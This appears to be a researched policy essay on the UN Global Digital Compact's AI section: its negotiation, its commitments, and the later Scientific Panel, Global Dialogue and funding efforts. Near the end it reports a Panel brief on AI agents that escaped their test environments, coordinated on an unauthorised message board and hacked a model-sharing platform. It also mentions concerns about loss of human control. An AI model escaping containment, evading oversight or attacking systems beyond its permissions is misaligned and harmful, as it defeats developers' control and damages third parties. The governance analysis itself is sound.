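The co-facilitators sent out Rev. 3 on Friday 12 July under a silence procedure, under which the text would count as agreed unless a state objected before the deadline. Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) gives the deadline as 3 p.m. in New York on Tuesday 16 July, while DENIC gives 17 July. Either way, delegations had only a few days to clear the whole Compact with their capitals. Surasky thought the decision diplomatically unwise.

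According to DENIC, more than ten states objected, and the EU, the United States, Russia and the G77 were among those that broke the silence procedure. Surasky adds Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The main critics of new UN bodies and the group that wanted the UN to lead had therefore objected to the same text. DENIC reports that Western states objected to the AI chapter, data governance, the follow-up provisions with their new institutions and processes, and the text's weak support for the IGF. Neither source explains the G77's objections to the AI chapter. Surasky describes clashes within the G77, and between the United States, China and the EU, which was more inclined to restrict AI.

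Objections under this procedure reopen only the disputed passages, according to the DNS Research Federation's analysis, *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024). Surasky learned indirectly that the disputed passages included paragraphs 49 to 56 of Rev. 3, which cover the panel and the dialogue, yet those paragraphs hardly changed before adoption. Paragraph 62, on financing, changed more but was not on Surasky's list, so the list was probably incomplete. Outsiders had to work from a leaked copy of Rev. 3 because the UN had not published it.

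The co-facilitators tried again with Rev. 4, dated 27 August, and set a deadline of 29 August. Alexander (2024), an internet policy specialist at American University, told a mailing list that the AI panel and "annual dialogue" remained. Neither Rev. 3 nor the adopted text calls the dialogue annual, so she was probably using the older name, though Rev. 4 may have briefly restored the word.

This silence procedure also failed, but apparently not because of AI. India, Eritrea, Iran and Russia were among the states that objected, mainly over human rights and the condemnation of internet shutdowns, according to DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024). Bilateral talks followed, and by 6 September there was another version. Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact* reports that close observers feared until late in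 the process that states would not adopt the Compact.

At the Summit of the Future on 22 September, Russia proposed a last-minute amendment to the Pact for the Future, to which the Compact is annexed. The amendment, which did not specifically concern AI, would have stated that the UN must not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The General Assembly voted by 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it, and then adopted the Pact and its annexes by consensus, meaning that no state forced a vote on the text. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation noted that not every state was satisfied with it.

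### What states agreed to in paragraphs 50 to 63

The final AI section covers 14 paragraphs, and its promises vary greatly in strength:

- Paragraphs 50 to 54 record shared views and broad promises, such as governing AI "in the public interest".
- Paragraph 55 sets general aims: scientific understanding, compatible approaches to governance, help for developing countries, and human oversight of AI.
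- Paragraph 56 commits states to establish the panel and start the dialogue.
- Paragraph 57 sends the details of both to later negotiations.
- Paragraph 58 calls on standards organisations to work together.
- Paragraphs 59 to 62 promise support for linguistic diversity and for AI capacity in developing countries, and encourage international partnerships.
- Paragraph 63 encourages investment and requests the financing options.

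Only paragraph 56 commits states to create anything new, and neither of the two bodies it sets up has power to make decisions. A state could honour most of the other commitments through programmes it already runs. The paragraphs on computing and training data set no amounts or deadlines, so it would be hard to show that a government had failed to meet them. Negotiation also weakened the commitment to the UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, which states would "adhere" to in the zero draft but only take into account in the final text.

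The Compact also applies only "in the non-military domain". This limit appeared in parts of Rev. 2, and in Rev. 3 the co-facilitators moved it to the preamble, where it covers the whole agreement. The Compact doesn't define the phrase, and participants on Alexander's mailing list wondered whether it would exclude intelligence work or national security in general. It does exclude military AI, which was part of the security problem Dwan discussed in Doha that December.

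Paragraph 57 did not specify how many experts the panel would have, who would choose them, how often it would report or who would pay. For the dialogue, states still had to settle how often it would meet, where, and what it would produce. The zero draft had specified some of these details. It would also have had co-facilitators draft the panel's terms in consultation with stakeholders, whereas the adopted text requires "an intergovernmental process" that includes consulting stakeholders. That gave governments firmer control over the design of both bodies. They did not agree on that design until 26 August 2025, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025).

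## Three disputes about the Compact and the evidence since 2024

The last dated evidence of Dwan in the Tech Envoy's office is from more than eight months before states settled those terms, and no source connects her with what came after. But in 2024 she replied in public to several of the main criticisms of the Compact, and it is fair to judge both the criticisms and her replies by later events.

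### A second track in New York

At the Columbia seminar in April 2024, Anriette Esterhuysen argued that "member states do not need another digital track", according to the Columbia Institute for Tele-Information. Developing countries were already sending delegates to WSIS meetings in Geneva, and she feared that a separate process in New York would fragment their efforts. The zero draft proposed a coordinating office in New York with a liaison in Geneva, but she wanted the office in Geneva and the liaison in New York. She agreed that UN agencies coordinated badly, but thought it naive to expect one central office to coordinate everything digital technology now affects, from food security to cybersecurity.

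The same month, ICT4Peace, a Geneva foundation, asked for the Compact to rely on WSIS and the IGF to carry out and review its commitments. Timea Suto of the International Chamber of Commerce extended the objection to the scientific panel. She doubted that the UN needed its own body because the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, already ran an observatory that tracked AI research and policy almost in real time. Her argument doesn't account for the many countries, a majority, that don't belong to the OECD and have no say in what it studies.

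Chris Buckridge gave the most concrete example of duplication. The Secretary-General's advisory body and an IGF network both reported on AI governance within the same year, but nobody brought the two efforts together, although the IGF group had suggested ways to close a gap that the advisory body identified. His example also supports the other side, because this duplication happened before the Compact existed and a competent coordinator might have prevented it.

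On the Geneva panel, Dwan told diplomats that they already worked across Geneva and New York in other fields. When she worked on arms control in Geneva, she said, "we made our annual pilgrimage to New York". According to Digital Watch, she accepted that the number of bodies was a problem and said a coordinating role for the Tech Envoy's office was meant to make things "less complicated". She doubted that anyone could reduce the number of digital events. She expected regional organisations and national governments to do most of the practical work, and pleaded for the Compact not to become "a UN digital conversation".

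The arms control comparison suits a large foreign ministry better than a mission with three diplomats. Sorina Teleanu gave a stronger defence. She asked where exactly the duplication was, and found little new in the draft apart from the AI bodies, some work on data governance and a high-level review. But she worried that small missions would struggle with separate reviews of the Compact, WSIS and the Sustainable Development Goals.

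On 24 December 2024 the General Assembly decided to turn the Tech Envoy's office into the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*. Its five tasks include coordinating digital work across the UN and supporting the Compact's follow-up. The UN's advisory committee on budgets shared some of the critics' worries. It wanted a full map of existing coordination mechanisms so that the new office would not duplicate them, and it advised against creating ten new posts. The Assembly's budget committee followed this advice, and the office started mainly with posts converted from its predecessor. It was far from the large central bureaucracy some critics expected, but the UN had evidently created it before working out what it should coordinate. Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, had already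 told Tech Policy Press in October 2024 that it was "highly unclear what gap it seeks to cover".

The IGF has done better than its defenders feared. According to *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (Schoemaker, 2026), the forum became permanent in December 2025, the year of the twenty-year WSIS review. This is the best evidence that the Compact did not displace the older institutions. The Global Dialogue is also alternating between Geneva, where it first met, and New York, where it will meet in May 2027, though small delegations still have to attend in both cities.

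Coordination has improved less. Emrys Schoemaker, who leads work on digital technology at the UN University's Centre for Policy Research, said that the UN's instruments on AI, data and connectivity "share a secretariat, but little else". This is a serious criticism from inside the UN system two years after the Compact's adoption, and it suggests that Dwan's hope for something simpler has not been met.

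Governments have created more bodies outside the UN. In July 2026, 29 countries led by China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, while the United States leads Pax Silica, a group that coordinates the AI supply chain. Schoemaker notes that each group chooses its members, so a country with little to offer may be left out of all of them. This strengthens the case for a forum open to everyone, though it also gives small ministries more meetings to follow. States could use the Compact's first review, due in 2027, to examine all these arrangements together, unless its scope is limited to the Compact's own paragraphs.

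### Money and enforcement

Dwan had conceded much of the second criticism by naming implementation and finance as the draft's two gaps. She thought it normal for a text signed by heads of state to leave out practical details, and expected governments to work on them over the next year. She wondered whether states or companies might then make pledges, though she warned that money would "always be quite difficult". Until then, she looked to national programmes, existing UN funds and public-private partnerships.

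Critics on the left objected to this dependence on companies. A commentary on Rev. 4, published by Bot Populi and attributed to IT for Change, argued that the Compact treated private investment as the answer to problems that markets had already failed to solve. It cited 2023 research by GSMA, the mobile operators' association, which found that only 5% of the world's people lived beyond the reach of mobile broadband, but another 38% lived within reach and did not use it. The number of Africans in this second group grew between 2014 and 2020, even as networks expanded. Price was a large part of the reason, since more than half the countries of sub-Saharan Africa had missed the UN target for affordable data.

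The commentary made a similar argument about AI. Meta's translation model for 200 languages, 54 of them African, performed poorly in Amharic, Tigrinya and two dialects of Twi. The local groups Ghana NLP and Lesan did better in these languages, yet investors still moved away from local companies. The commentary therefore called for public money from abroad, raised partly through a tax the Secretary-General had once proposed on large digital platforms. It also suggested building AI models in a publicly funded international laboratory like the physics centre CERN.

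The GSMA figures are good evidence that building networks does not by itself bring people online. They are weaker evidence for public finance, since a government could also require companies to charge less. The translation example is only one case, but it shows how a free product from a rich company can leave a country with a worse service and fewer companies able to improve it.

The other weakness was enforcement. ICT4Peace complained that the zero draft left matters such as internet shutdowns to the goodwill of states, without any monitoring. Dwan had defended non-binding texts as more agile, but the follow-up to the Compact was slow. States took eleven months to agree terms for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and another five or six to appoint the Panel's members. The Dialogue first met almost 22 months after the Compact was adopted.

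Dwan also relied on regular reviews against targets, but the AI section of the Compact contains few targets. Schoemaker suggests that states examine one another's records, as they already do on human rights in the Universal Periodic Review. This would give Dwan's idea some force without a treaty, but no digital agreement yet requires such reviews. Investors may provide some pressure in the meantime. Lauren Compere of Boston Common Asset Management told Tech Policy Press that a global framework lets investors make the same demands of every company.

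Funding has been even slower. According to IISD, the Secretary-General asked for $8.5 million to start carrying out the whole Pact for the Future in 2025, but states approved $2.9 million. That money was for the UN's own work, and giving poorer countries access to AI would cost far more.

The Compact had left it to Guterres to suggest how to pay for that access. In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, he called for a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). He said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. The target was thirty times the sum that the co-facilitators had put in the zero draft and later removed. The fund would pay for much the same things as the one Dwan had described in Geneva.

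Five months later, Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported that he was still promising to present recommendations for the fund "soon". Schoemaker listed the fund as a proposal in September, and it was still one in November. None of these accounts names a donor. By July, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-backed network on AI training and skills. That is real progress, though nominating a centre is easier than paying for computing power in another country.

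The latest proposals again depend on voluntary funding. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, participants suggested that governments, companies and philanthropists pay for regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's closing statement urged all three groups to invest more in poorer countries. IT for Change's complaint about the Compact applies equally to these proposals. Dwan was right about the financial gap in May 2024, and governments still have not filled it.

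### Inequality and the most advanced models

The third dispute is about priorities. Esterhuysen thought the Compact focused too much on AI, which was neither new nor the only emerging technology that mattered. A more pressing objection today is that a process built around development cannot deal with the dangers of the most advanced models. The UN's report of the August 2025 resolution, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, describes the Panel and the Dialogue as means to "promote sustainable development and bridge digital divides". A late draft of the resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), limited both to non-military AI. Almost 200 governments also have to agree, while a few companies in two countries build most of the systems of greatest concern.

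Dwan had played down risk as the Panel's main subject, but in practice the Panel has given it a good deal of attention.

States created the Panel and the Dialogue on 26 August 2025 without a vote, according to the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The United States could have forced a vote. On the same day it cast the only vote against a resolution on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states.

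By February 2026 the United States had taken a harder line. When Guterres proposed the Panel's 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, it asked for a recorded vote and objected to the Panel's creation, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. It lost by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay on its side and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted that a vote had been held, according to the United Nations. The result isolated the United States, which has many of the leading AI companies, but did not bring it into the process.

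The members serve in a personal capacity for three years and report annually, so states restored the yearly timetable that the co-facilitators had cut from the Compact. Their preliminary report came out on 6 July 2026, less than five months after their term began. It warned that safeguards were failing to keep pace with what AI could do, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) lists some of its other findings:

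- Nobody has robust ways to evaluate autonomous AI agents, which act with little human direction.
- AI-generated child abuse images and sexual deepfakes are spreading.
- Building AI infrastructure on a large scale damages the environment.
- More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, most of them voluntary, and companies run much of the governance themselves.

In September the Panel went further and published a brief on agents that act against their developers' intentions. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the brief described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments in July, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The brief came after the attack, so it was not the early warning that the zero draft had envisaged. But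 it dealt with risk, and it served the purpose that Dwan had described by giving every government, including those with no experts of their own, an explanation within about two months.

Another brief, in November, connected the two priorities. AI models perform much worse in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, and can also be less safe in them, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The Panel therefore saw value in countries testing systems in their own languages. For this kind of danger, Dwan was right to refuse to choose between reducing inequality and improving safety. Her argument is weaker for an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory, because better testing in countries such as Barbados would do little to stop it.

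The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before joined any discussion on AI. That is hard to take literally, since all UN members could join the Compact negotiations. He presumably meant the summits and smaller groups elsewhere. Even so, the figure supports Dwan's argument that most countries lacked a place in the debate.

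The results were modest. The two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September in which the protection of children stood out, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The Center points out that broad participation makes the forum legitimate but also makes agreement on substance harder. The next co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings when the Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

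Costa Rica made one of the more practical proposals in Geneva, a minimum level of compatibility between national systems by 2027. Chatham House suggests that this could include shared terms, comparable risk categories and common ways of reporting incidents. States could agree on these even while the great powers compete. Chatham House also says that the Dialogue cannot bind the United States or China.

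Some of the most important talks on the dangers of AI have taken place outside the Dialogue. On 23 September 2026 France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador took the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation, which also mentions a narrow deal between China and the United States on AI incidents. Unlike the Dialogue, the Council can make decisions that bind states, but China and the United States can each veto them.

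Kratsios's objection suggests that the development agenda is not the main obstacle. The United States would resist a UN forum devoted entirely to advanced models just as much, perhaps more, and the developing countries that now support the process might lose interest. The critics' argument about attention is stronger, because a two-day meeting on everything from children's safety to computing power can't examine any one danger closely.

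Guterres nevertheless asked for much more at the Barbados summit in November. He called for a global framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules and independent oversight of advanced models. Xinhua reports that he wanted states to develop it within a year. allAfrica quotes him asking them only to "begin discussions", which is far more realistic, given how long they took to agree on the terms for one panel and one meeting. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for the framework.

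Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to an AI model in an emergency, and wanted this to be a condition of buying the model. This form of control would not need American consent. Barbados is too small a customer to insist on such a condition by itself, but a large group of countries could, and the Global Dialogue is one of the few places where they all meet.
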